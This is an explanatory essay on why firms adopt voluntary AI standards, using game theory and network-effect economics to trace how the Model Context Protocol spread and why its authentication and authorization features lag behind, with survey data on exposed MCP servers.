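# Voluntary AI standards: why firms adopt them, and when competition undermines shared safety

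## What voluntary AI standards are, and who gains when a firm adopts one

A voluntary standard is a documented rule, method or specification that a firm may adopt although no law requires it to. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence adopt many such standards. A company may follow a published protocol so that its chatbot can open a customer's calendar, organise its internal risk management around an international standard, or publish a policy on what it will do if one of its models turns out to be able to help someone build a weapon. Adopting any of these takes money and engineers' time. The benefits may go to the adopter, or mostly to competitors or people who never deal with the company. Whether a standard spreads depends a great deal on who benefits.

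Official definitions of a standard are narrower. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, reproduced in Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), reserves the word "standard" for a document that a recognised body has approved and that nobody has to comply with. If compliance is mandatory, the document is a "technical regulation". In *Circular No. A-119*, which instructs federal agencies on using private standards, the US Office of Management and Budget counts management practices and formats for exchanging information as standards but excludes institutional codes of ethics. For a "voluntary consensus standard", it also expects an open and balanced drafting process, an appeals process and general agreement at the end. A safety policy that one AI company writes for itself would fail most of those tests. The wider sense of the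 word includes such policies, and who approved the document matters little to the economics of adoption.

Voluntary standards can become mandatory. According to the Standards Alliance handbook, a standard becomes a legal requirement once a regulation refers to it, wherever that regulation applies. Companies' voluntary practices can also become mandatory. Gupta (2024) notes in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* that social media platforms set up complaint procedures on their own initiative years before the European Union's Digital Services Act required them.

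### A protocol, two management standards and a set of promises

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) uses a scheme from Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann that sorts AI standards by purpose into five classes, ranging from shared terminology to the interfaces between systems. Three broader categories are enough for thinking about a firm's incentives: compatibility protocols, management standards and safety commitments.

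A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. The leading example in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The Model Context Protocol specification describes three parts: a "host", which is the AI application a person uses; a "client", which is a connector inside the host; and a "server", which is a service that offers data or tools, such as a document store. They exchange messages in a common format. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation. A calendar company that builds one MCP server can make its calendar available to any application with a working MCP client.

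Adoption is not a single expense. The version of July 2026 abolished the opening handshake and the sessions on which some developers had built their software, and the maintainers warned on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that moving over would carry some cost. They also promised at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. (Developers were by then downloading the main software kits close to half a billion times a month.)

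Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol blog, 2025). The foundation's board handles budgets and membership, while the project's maintainers control the technical direction. Maintainers serve as individuals under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, and companies have no seats. A core group votes on written proposals to change the specification, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision.

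Management standards concern how an organisation runs itself. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 by a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private bodies in which national delegations have equal votes. According to ISO (2023), adopting it means setting up policies and procedures for governing AI across the whole organisation, in a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, rather than examining the details of particular AI applications. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the British standards body, describes the result as certifiable, so a third party can confirm that a firm meets the standard and the firm can show buyers the certificate. The certificate is evidence about the firm's procedures but doesn't establish whether any given model is safe.

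The other well-known management standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, is also voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it on instructions from Congress and released it in January 2023. Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the work took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A version for banks and insurers, which is voluntary too, shows more concretely how much work is involved. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* counts 230 controls in it. For example, a bank that follows them writes a policy on acceptable uses of AI, sets criteria for choosing outside AI suppliers, and examines a system's privacy risks and records what it finds.

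A firm that adopts someone else's standard also takes on the risk that the standard will change. NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and according to a notice on the framework's web page, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that nine trade associations asked the Commerce Department in February 2026 to leave the core structure alone, partly for the sake of companies that had already invested heavily in using the framework.

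Safety commitments are a looser category. The main ones come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier safety framework is a policy in which such a company publishes the safeguards it will require of itself if its models have dangerous capabilities. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year. Adopting a framework means running the tests it describes and, if the results are bad, paying for stronger protection or holding the model back.

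A firm that writes its own standard decides how much to promise and can rewrite the promise later. Gupta gives a small example of how uneven self-written practice can be. Many developers publish "model cards", short fact sheets about a model, and each chooses what to include. Meta disclosed the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but had not done so for Llama 2.

Both the management standards and the frontier frameworks are safety standards in that they are meant to reduce harm, including to people who are not the firm's customers. Harm to non-customers complicates the economics of adoption.

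### Games that firms play

Suppose a developer spends a month, at its own expense, checking whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the check prevents an attack, the people who would have been harmed benefit without paying for it, and so do rival AI companies that might have faced public anger afterwards. Economists call this benefit an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and that the price does not reflect. A rival that benefits from other firms' checks while skipping its own is free riding.

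Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help predict what firms will do in such a position. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. This makes an equilibrium stable even when its outcome is bad.

In a coordination game, each party does best by matching what the others do. Driving is the usual example. Drivers want to keep to whichever side everyone else uses, so there are two equilibria, left and right, and police hardly need to enforce either.

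In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. In the story behind the name, two prisoners can each shorten their own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

### Ten firms and a cost of 6

The same adoption cost can lead to either game, as an example with ten identical firms shows. Each firm decides once whether to adopt a standard, and adoption costs 6. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

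The first case is a compatibility standard. An adopter gains 1 for every other firm that has adopted, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Adopting costs 6, so it is worth *k* − 6 to a firm when *k* others have adopted. A firm that adopts alone loses 6. It breaks even with six other adopters and comes out ahead with seven or more. If all ten firms adopt, each gains 9 − 6 = 3.

This is a coordination game. Universal adoption is an equilibrium because a firm's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it left. Universal abstention is also an equilibrium, because a firm that adopted alone would lose 6. The critical mass, the number of adopters beyond which further firms gain by adopting, is six.

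Now suppose the ten firms are considering a safety standard that also costs each adopter 6. Each adopter creates a benefit of 1 for every firm, itself included, perhaps because each avoided accident protects the whole industry's reputation. If *k* other firms adopt, a firm that joins them gets *k* + 1 − 6 = *k* − 5, while a firm that stays out gets *k*. Adopting therefore lowers a firm's own payoff by 5, however many others adopt.

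| Other firms that adopt | Compatibility: adopt | Compatibility: stay out | Safety: adopt | Safety: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

So every firm stays out and gets 0, although universal adoption would have given each of them 10 − 6 = 4. If all ten did adopt, a firm that then defected would get 9 instead of 4, and the other nine would each drop from 4 to 3. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. It has no critical mass, because however many firms have adopted, the next one still does better by staying out.

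Compatibility standards have externalities, as safety standards do. A fifth firm would refuse to adopt the compatibility standard because it would gain 4 and pay 6, even though its adoption would give 1 to each of the four existing adopters and leave the five firms 2 better off in total. The difference is that a firm that stays out still receives the benefits of safety but not those of compatibility.

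The trap exists only when adopting costs a firm more (here, 6) than its own share of the benefit (1) but less than the benefit to all the firms together (10). If the firms are not identical, one may be so exposed to accidents that its own caution is worth 7 to it. That firm would adopt without prompting, and the other nine would free ride on it. If each adoption also spared the public harm worth 20, the case for adopting would be far stronger, but each of the identical firms would still lose 5 by adopting, because the benefit to people outside the industry isn't part of its private calculation.

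### Changing the payoffs

A firm in this position will adopt only if something outweighs its loss of 5. A buyer, an insurer or a government could pay each adopter a reward, and any reward above 5 would make adopting the better choice whatever the other firms do. A reward of 4 would not change any firm's decision, since each would still be 1 worse off for adopting. A penalty above 5 on firms that don't adopt would work just as well and cost less to run. Rewarding ten firms costs more than 50 in total, while a penalty that works collects nothing because every firm adopts.

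The reward could instead grow with adoption, giving each adopter 1 for every other firm that adopts. If *k* others have adopted, adopting changes a firm's payoff by *k* − 5, so the firm gains by adopting only when more than five others have. This makes the safety standard a coordination game. Universal adoption would be stable once reached, with each firm receiving 4 plus a reward of 9, but universal abstention would also be stable, because a firm that adopted alone would still lose 5.

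The reward for adopting a voluntary standard could plausibly grow with the number of adopters. In their letter about the NIST framework, quoted in ABA Banking Journal, the trade associations praised it for giving all parties a "common language". A bank gains much more from a shared vocabulary for risk when most of its suppliers use it than when none of them know it. The associations were lobbying to keep a voluntary framework that their members like, so their praise is weak evidence of how large the benefit is. But it does suggest that a document about managing risk can, to some degree, attract firms the way a compatibility standard does, by becoming more useful as more of them adopt it.

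Real standards generally mix both kinds of benefit. The Model Context Protocol specification includes security principles alongside its message formats. For example, a host must get the user's explicit consent before it runs any tool. But the specification states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, so a developer can gain the compatibility and still skimp on the consent screens. ISO lists reputation and cost savings among the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001, and those go to the adopter. Such private gains reduce the problem but may not remove it. If adopting the safety standard in the ten-firm example also brought a firm 3 in new business, its loss from adopting would fall from 5 to 2, and a reward of slightly more than 2 would be enough to make adopting worthwhile.

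## How network effects spread a compatibility standard

A standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it. In the ten-firm example, all of the compatibility standard's value came from this effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct network effects from indirect ones. A direct effect comes from contact between users, as when a telephone becomes more useful to its owner because more households have one. An indirect effect works through a complementary product. Someone who buys a personal computer may never contact another owner, but still benefits from other owners because companies write more software for a machine that more people have.

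MCP's network effects are mostly indirect. When one AI application adopts the protocol, its users give calendar companies and document stores more reason to build MCP servers, and rival applications can use those servers too. The protocol also saves work, because connecting ten applications to a hundred services takes only ten clients and a hundred servers, instead of 1,000 connectors, one for each pair.

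### When joining pays

Let *a* be what a standard is worth to a firm on its own, *b* the value that each other adopter adds, *n* the number of others the firm expects to adopt, and *c* the cost of switching from whatever it uses now. Adopting pays when

*a* + *bn* > *c*.

The critical mass is therefore (*c* − *a*)/*b*. In the ten-firm example *a* was 0, *b* was 1 and *c* was 6, which gives six.

Real firms differ in their switching costs. Suppose that 100 firms each get a value of 2 from a standard, plus 0.1 for every other adopter, and that their switching costs run evenly from 5 to 9. (With this many firms, it makes almost no difference whether a firm counts itself.) If they all expect 52 adopters, the standard is worth 7.2 to each, and 55 firms have costs below that. If firms then expect 55 adopters, 62 find it worthwhile, then 80, then all of them. Had they started by expecting 48, only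 45 would have adopted, then 37, then 17, then none. If they expected exactly 50, then 50 would adopt, but the slightest error would send adoption up or down, which economists call tipping.

So the same firms, with the same costs, can end up with universal adoption or none, depending on what they expect one another to do. A sponsor can try to change those expectations, for example by announcing well-known partners. It can also raise *a*, the standard's value to a firm that adopts alone, so that adoption can start even if firms expect no one else to adopt. If *a* were 5.2 in this example, five firms would adopt at first. Adoption would then grow to 17 firms, then 47, then all 100.

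Tipping is not inevitable. A firm that can cheaply support two standards doesn't have to choose between them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, points out that two technologies can go on sharing a market if the benefit of further adopters levels off.

### Why a large firm may refuse

Katz and Shapiro built buyers' expectations into a model of competing firms. Each buyer will pay a basic amount of at most *A* for the product, plus an amount *v*(*y*) that depends on the size *y* of the network the buyer expects to join. If all firms together sell *z* units, a firm can charge *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*. The model sets production costs to zero for simplicity, so each firm does best by selling a quantity equal to its price. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the buyers' expectations turn out to be correct.

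Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10 and *v*(*y*) is 20(1 − e^(−*y*/10)), which rises quickly at first and levels off towards 20. Two firms sell incompatible products, and buyers expect everybody to choose the first firm. It sells about 12 units at a price of about 12 and earns about 144. The second firm, whose expected network is zero, could charge only 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, so it sells nothing, as buyers expected. With the same tastes and costs, there is also an equilibrium in which buyers expect the firms to split the market evenly and the firms do so.

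If the first firm, which has the whole market, made its product compatible with its rival's, the two products would form one large network, and each firm would sell about 9 units and earn about 79. Total profit would rise from 144 to about 157, and the buyers' gains would more than double. But the first firm's own profit would fall by 65, so it would refuse unless its rival could pay it between 65 and 79 to agree.

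Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it leaves society worse off. In a survey of later research, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, because it can be more profitable even when it is inefficient, especially for a dominant firm.

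A large firm that is reluctant to make its products compatible can block a standard that needs joint agreement, because every participant has a veto. It has no such veto over an adapter, which another firm can build alone. Katz and Shapiro's example is a program that Honeywell developed in the 1960s so that its mainframe computers could run software written for IBM's. They add that a firm may not need a physical adapter if it can design its product to another network's specifications. A published protocol makes this easy because it gives other firms those specifications.

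### Waiting for someone else to move

Even firms that would all prefer a new standard may stay with the old one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this excess inertia in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), and attributed it to firms' uncertainty about each other's preferences. Suppose two firms would each gain 1 if both switched, and a firm that switched alone would lose 4. If each knows the other's gains and losses, one can switch, confident that the other will follow. But if neither is sure, a firm will go first only if it thinks the chance of being followed is above 80 percent. Two firms that each put the chance at 70 percent will both wait, although either would have followed the other.

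Farrell and Saloner described the successful case as a bandwagon. The firms that most want the new standard adopt it first, and firms that would never have gone first follow once they see that they won't be alone. A firm that is not very worried about adopting alone is therefore valuable to the other firms that want the change.

Firms can also coordinate on a standard by talking to each other. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees, in which firms negotiate before committing to a standard, with a simple form of market leadership, in which one firm commits irrevocably and hopes others follow. Market leadership requires no meetings, but it fails if two firms commit to different standards at the same time.

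Rysman identifies a more self-interested reason for delay. Where competition is fierce, a firm that sells the same format as everyone else can't charge much for it, so firms may deliberately split between two standards. Buyers then wait because they can't tell which standard will last. In Rysman's model, eliminating one standard ends the delay, and buyers adopt the other immediately.

### A lead of 21 adopters

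Once adoption starts, chance can determine which standard wins. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled two technologies, A and B, that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. There are two equally common types of adopter. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. If nobody has adopted either technology, the first type gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and the second type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every previous adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for both types. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is then worth more to them, and never switch.

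At first each type picks its favourite, and the lead moves back and forth depending on who happens to arrive. The table shows one possible run from the point of view of those who naturally prefer B.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A to a B-preferrer | Value of B to a B-preferrer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 55 | 45 | 13.5 | 14.5 | B |
| 80 | 60 | 16.0 | 16.0 | either |
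| 81 | 60 | 16.1 | 16.0 | A |
| 181 | 60 | 26.1 | 16.0 | A |

Once A is 21 adopters ahead, every later adopter chooses it, which Arthur called lock-in. If a few more people who preferred B had arrived early, B would have won instead. As with a long series of coin tosses, one technology is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, after an average of 441 adopters. Knowing the two types' preferences is not enough to predict which technology it will be.

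Lock-in also increases the subsidy needed to change an adopter's choice. With A ahead by 81 to 60, a payment of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade the next adopter who prefers B to choose it. A hundred adopters later, the payment would have to exceed 10.

In this run neither technology is better overall, so the accident does little harm. Arthur's more troubling case has only one type of adopter. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. Yet if the first hundred people had all chosen B, their total payoff would have been 1,885 instead of 1,495.

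### How often does a bad standard win?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought economists gave such examples far too much weight. If people can see that B will be better, someone has an incentive to get it started. Suppose a company owns B. It can pay the first adopter 6 to cover the difference from A, the second 5.7, and so on. After twenty adopters, B is worth as much as an unused A, and the company has paid about 63. It could then charge the next eighty adopters up to 948 in total before any of them preferred A. Arthur ruled this out by assuming that nobody owned or promoted either technology and that adopters did not look ahead.

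In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence, the influence of early choices on later ones, into three degrees. In the mildest, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people had a feasible way to do better and did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure, and they doubt that anyone has found a real case. In a separate paper, they argue that ownership and contracts can deal with many network effects, which are then not externalities.

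Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened the best-known examples of inferior standards surviving. The economist Paul David had argued that the QWERTY keyboard was an inferior layout that survived because typists trained on it and offices bought machines to suit the typists. He repeated a claim that retraining on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. As Puffert recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the strongest claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent. With an advantage that small, retraining is probably not worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that Betamax, the supposedly superior video format that lost to VHS, was not better for most consumers, who wanted longer tapes.

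David replied that the third degree was an incoherent category and that his critics had missed the point. Puffert replied more usefully that most of the disputed cases involve people who could not foresee what they would later need, and that nobody then knows which technology to subsidise. Early railway builders chose track gauges for local traffic. Spain's gauge later became a nuisance for trade with the rest of Europe, but conversion was too expensive, at an estimated 5 billion dollars. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify this as second degree, but the cost is real, and a different early choice would have avoided it.

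Britain's small coal wagons are a harder case for the sceptics to explain. According to research that Puffert describes, larger wagons and matching equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry old ones at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation. The railways also would have saved little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons remained in use until the government nationalised the mines and the railways after the Second World War. Puffert acknowledges, however, that nobody has shown that the gains from reforming the rules earlier would have exceeded the costs.

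The sceptics seem right that a market rarely stays with a much worse standard when switching is easy and inexpensive and somebody can profit from organising the switch. But a market can still easily get stuck when the standard has no owner, the future is unclear or many parties must move together. New technology tends to meet at least one of these conditions, an unclear future.

### Fighting over a standard or sharing one

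Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, treat compatibility as a choice between two kinds of competition. Rivals can compete to establish a standard, or they can share one and compete within it on price and quality. Firms in the same industry sometimes disagree about which kind they prefer.

In the earlier illustration, the winner of the whole market earned 144, and two firms sharing a standard earned 79 each. A firm with an even chance of winning should expect 72 from a fight for the market, so it would do better to share. It will prefer to fight if it puts its chance above about 55 percent, and two confident firms can both believe their chances are that high. The costs of the fight (early losses on price, payments to partners, buyers who wait) raise the threshold.

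Makers of compact discs and DVDs agreed on common formats from the start, but Sony and JVC could not agree on one for videocassettes and competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. JVC gave up exclusive control of VHS and shared it with several large competitors, who quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity, while Sony went ahead without major partners. VHS gained the larger network, and Puffert cites evidence that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed it because they saw others doing so and concluded that it would win.

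When a large firm doesn't want its products to work with a small rival's, but the rival does, the result depends on whether the large firm can keep the rival out. Patents and secret interfaces help it do so. A company that publishes an open specification gives up that power, so it must expect to gain more from a wider network than it loses by letting rivals in.

### How MCP spread

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its chatbot had far fewer users than OpenAI's ChatGPT, so Katz and Shapiro's analysis suggests that Anthropic would favour compatibility. OpenAI's support is more surprising because its network was larger. It announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google followed in April. By December, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it, and there were more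 than 10,000 active public servers.

OpenAI could not block MCP, because anyone could write an MCP server without its consent. Once enough services had done so, staying out would have meant doing without them or persuading each one to build a second connector. Adopting MCP also did not require OpenAI to give Anthropic access to ChatGPT's users. People choose a chatbot mostly for what it can do, and the companies could keep competing on that. Perhaps neither company thought a standard for connecting tools was worth fighting over. This explanation fits the theory, but neither company's internal reasoning is public.

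MCP also had some value to a lone adopter, because a developer who built one of the first servers could connect it to Anthropic's own Claude application. In Farrell and Saloner's terms, Anthropic supplied market leadership. It committed first and others followed, with no committee negotiating the original design.

The Model Context Protocol moved to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg supported the new body, along with its three founding companies. In July 2026, the protocol's blog reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code for building clients and servers.

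Google's Agent2Agent protocol followed a similar course. Google announced it in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. While MCP links an AI application to tools and data, Agent2Agent lets one AI agent find another, learn what it can do and hand it a task. A travel-booking agent might use Agent2Agent to pass a booking to an airline's agent, which would look up seats through MCP. Google presented the two protocols as complements, and to the extent that they are, the spread of one makes the other more useful. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol was a closer substitute, and its developers merged their work into Agent2Agent in August 2025.

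### Why give a successful standard away?

After a company has spent money building on a competitor's standard, the competitor could change the specification to suit its own products, tell its own engineers about changes first, or start to charge. If *h* is the loss a firm expects from such behaviour, adopting is worthwhile only when *a* + *bn* > *c* + *h*. Handing the standard to a neutral body reduces *h* for every potential adopter at once. In a market close to its tipping point, even a small reduction could have a large effect on adoption.

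The Linux Foundation is a credible recipient because rivals already depend on it for other shared software. This includes Kubernetes, a system from Google for running programs across many machines, and PyTorch, a toolkit from Meta for building AI models. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the donation was meant to ensure vendor-neutrality and long-term independence.

The largest rivals adopted MCP months before the transfer, so neutral ownership cannot explain their decision. It more likely affected how much they and others were willing to build afterwards. The donation also changed less than it might appear, because the same maintainers kept running the project. One of the two lead maintainers listed on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), is David Soria Parra, who helped create the protocol at Anthropic.

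Anthropic still gains from the standard it gave up. Its directory for Claude listed over 75 connectors in December 2025 and over 950 by July 2026, when millions of people used them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Companies build these connectors partly because ChatGPT's users can reach them too, so Anthropic's rivals help to fill Claude's directory. Anthropic also sells features around the protocol. Administrators can connect a whole workforce to approved services through the company login, and a feature still in preview lets Claude reach servers inside a private network. This is competition within a standard, as Besen and Farrell describe it. Anthropic has lost the chance to keep the connectors to itself, but there would probably have been far fewer of them without its rivals' users.

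Shared governance can also ease lock-in by coordinating changes to a standard. When the July 2026 version of the protocol dropped the old method of keeping sessions, someone had to organise the change for thousands of independent developers. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that GitHub, the code-hosting service, updated its server before the new version was official, and that all four main SDKs kept working with older software, so most developers could stay connected without changing anything. The railways had no equivalent for their coal wagons. Backward compatibility is fairly easy to provide in software, and a body that maintains both the rules and the code can save adopters from guessing when the others will move.

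### What the download figures count

In December 2025 the project reported over 97 million SDK downloads a month. *MCP is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from the foundation, dates this figure to March 2026, three months after the project published it. The figure can't be compared directly with the nearly 500 million reached by July, because Anthropic described the earlier number as covering the Python and TypeScript kits, while the later one covers all the top-tier kits, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists as TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. In July Anthropic said that monthly downloads had passed 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. All of these figures come from organisations with a stake in the protocol's success, though they all show very fast growth.

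Download counts are also a poor measure of how many users there are. A company's automated tests may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and another program may include it as a component that nobody runs. A developer who installs it once and serves a million customers adds only one download. The growth of Claude's directory is probably better evidence of network effects, because each entry is a service that somebody thought worth connecting. Neither number measures how well anyone has followed the specification, since a server with weak authentication adds as much to the total as a secure one.

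## Why safety features can lag behind the standard that carries them

A standard can spread quickly while adoption of its safety features lags. Suppose a company sets up an MCP server so that AI applications can search its customer records. The server is useful as soon as it goes live, and if it doesn't work, somebody quickly complains. Checking who is connecting (authentication) and what they may do (authorization) has no such immediate benefit. These checks help only if somebody later tries to access the records without permission, and then much of the benefit goes to the customers whose details stay private.

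Suppose the connection is worth 10 to the company and costs 4 to build. A login system would cost another 3, and would spare the company an expected loss of 1 and its customers an expected loss of 5. The company ends up with 5 without the login and 3 with it, so it leaves the login out, although including it would make the company and its customers together 3 better off.

Network effects don't help much here, because every new AI application that supports MCP makes the server more valuable whether or not the server has a login.

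### What happens to a developer who skips a clause

The size of the lag depends on what a developer loses by leaving a protection out. MCP's rules on access cover the whole range.

The least strict safety clauses are optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lets developers choose whether to support authorization. An earlier page on remote connections, from Model Context Protocol (2025), recommends that servers authenticate every connection, but servers that skip this step still connect normally.

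Developers who do support authorization face strict requirements. For example, a server must check that each access token, the digital pass that a client presents, was meant for that server. But a server that skips this check works just as well for honest users, so nobody notices the omission unless they test for it.

A protection is self-enforcing only when the connection fails without it. If a server rejects every request without a valid token, the maker of a client has to build a login even if nobody inspects the client, because otherwise its users will see an error message.

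### 7,973 servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reported how developers had handled these choices. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines and services on the internet, for traces typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A program then sent each address MCP's opening message and kept those that replied properly, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that didn't belong.

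Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) exposed their tools to anyone who connected. Another 29 percent used fixed keys, which work much like passwords. The remaining 30.45 percent used OAuth, the system behind "sign in with Google" buttons, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password.

The 40.55 percent figure probably overstates the danger. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold anything sensitive. A server that offers only public information may not need a login. But one of the open servers gave access to a company's customer database. The company had intended it for internal use, but anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

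The servers with OAuth had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let a stranger take over an account. The most common kind, present in 96.6 percent of the servers, involved how a server registers new client programs. The servers' developers had adopted the optional protection but made mistakes in details that an honest user would never notice.

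Those 119 servers are not a random sample. The researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers and kept the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration of new clients. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login after all, 573 that they could not test and seven that behaved abnormally. Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 had strict corporate access controls that blocked the researchers, so the study may well have missed some of the best protected servers. The 119 make up about 5 percent of the OAuth servers, and their failure rate is weak evidence about the other 95 percent.

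A later survey, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), audited 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth. Servers without OAuth may still require a key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70 percent, though the two samples came from different sources. Padilla also found that 41.6 percent of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, which fits with many of them being experiments.

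### Stricter rules, still optional

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization framework. As Zhou and colleagues note, MCP began as a tool for connecting programs on a user's own computer, where a login matters less. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) shows that a framework based on OAuth was added in March 2025. In June 2025 the maintainers required servers to check whom a token was meant for, and in November they changed the preferred way for an unfamiliar client to identify itself.

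Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 and in its successor of July 2026. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for remote connections from March 2025, but that is true only for servers whose developers choose to support authorization.

The July 2026 release tightened the rules for those who opt in. When a user logs in, the client must now check which login service sent the response, if the response names one. According to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), the previous version only encouraged this check. The client must also reject a response without a name if the login service has announced that it supplies one. If the service has announced nothing, the client continues the login.

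The maintainers intend to close this gap. According to Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026), a future version will expect clients to reject every response that lacks the name. Operators whose login services still omit it will then lose MCP users, which gives them a much stronger incentive to add it than a recommendation does. The change is delayed because a client that rejected such responses today would cut its users off from every service that had not yet updated.

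The same release introduced a rule that a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project's test suite covers it. The maintainers also use that suite to score the official software kits. This testing should help developers who build on the kits, but it does not check the servers they go on to run. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) presents the tighter rules as part of making MCP ready for very large companies, so demand from buyers may be one reason for them.

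### How earlier security protocols got started

Internet engineers faced the same difficulty long before MCP. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* attributes the failure of internet security protocols mainly to misunderstood risks and unmet user requirements rather than to technical faults. It also counts economics and usability as key factors. Ozment and Schechter (2006) modelled the economics in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, starting from the critical-mass problem that any compatibility standard faces.

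Authentication is also difficult to introduce gradually. When only some people sign their emails digitally, an unsigned message may be a forgery or may come from an honest person who hasn't adopted signatures. Recipients who accept unsigned mail get little protection, but those who reject it miss messages from everyone who doesn't sign.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Adopting signatures costs a firm 5. Protection against forgery is worth 20 if all its correspondents sign, and proportionally less if fewer do. The firm's mail as a whole is worth 100. If a share *x* of its correspondents sign, adopting signatures and rejecting unsigned mail pays when

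20*x* > 5 + 100(1 − *x*),

which means that more than 87.5 percent must already sign. If the firm knew which correspondents signed, it could reject unsigned mail that claimed to come from them and accept the rest. It would lose no honest mail, and the threshold would fall to 25 percent. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of addresses, would supply this knowledge, because the owner of a domain could publish a signed statement there that it authenticates its messages.

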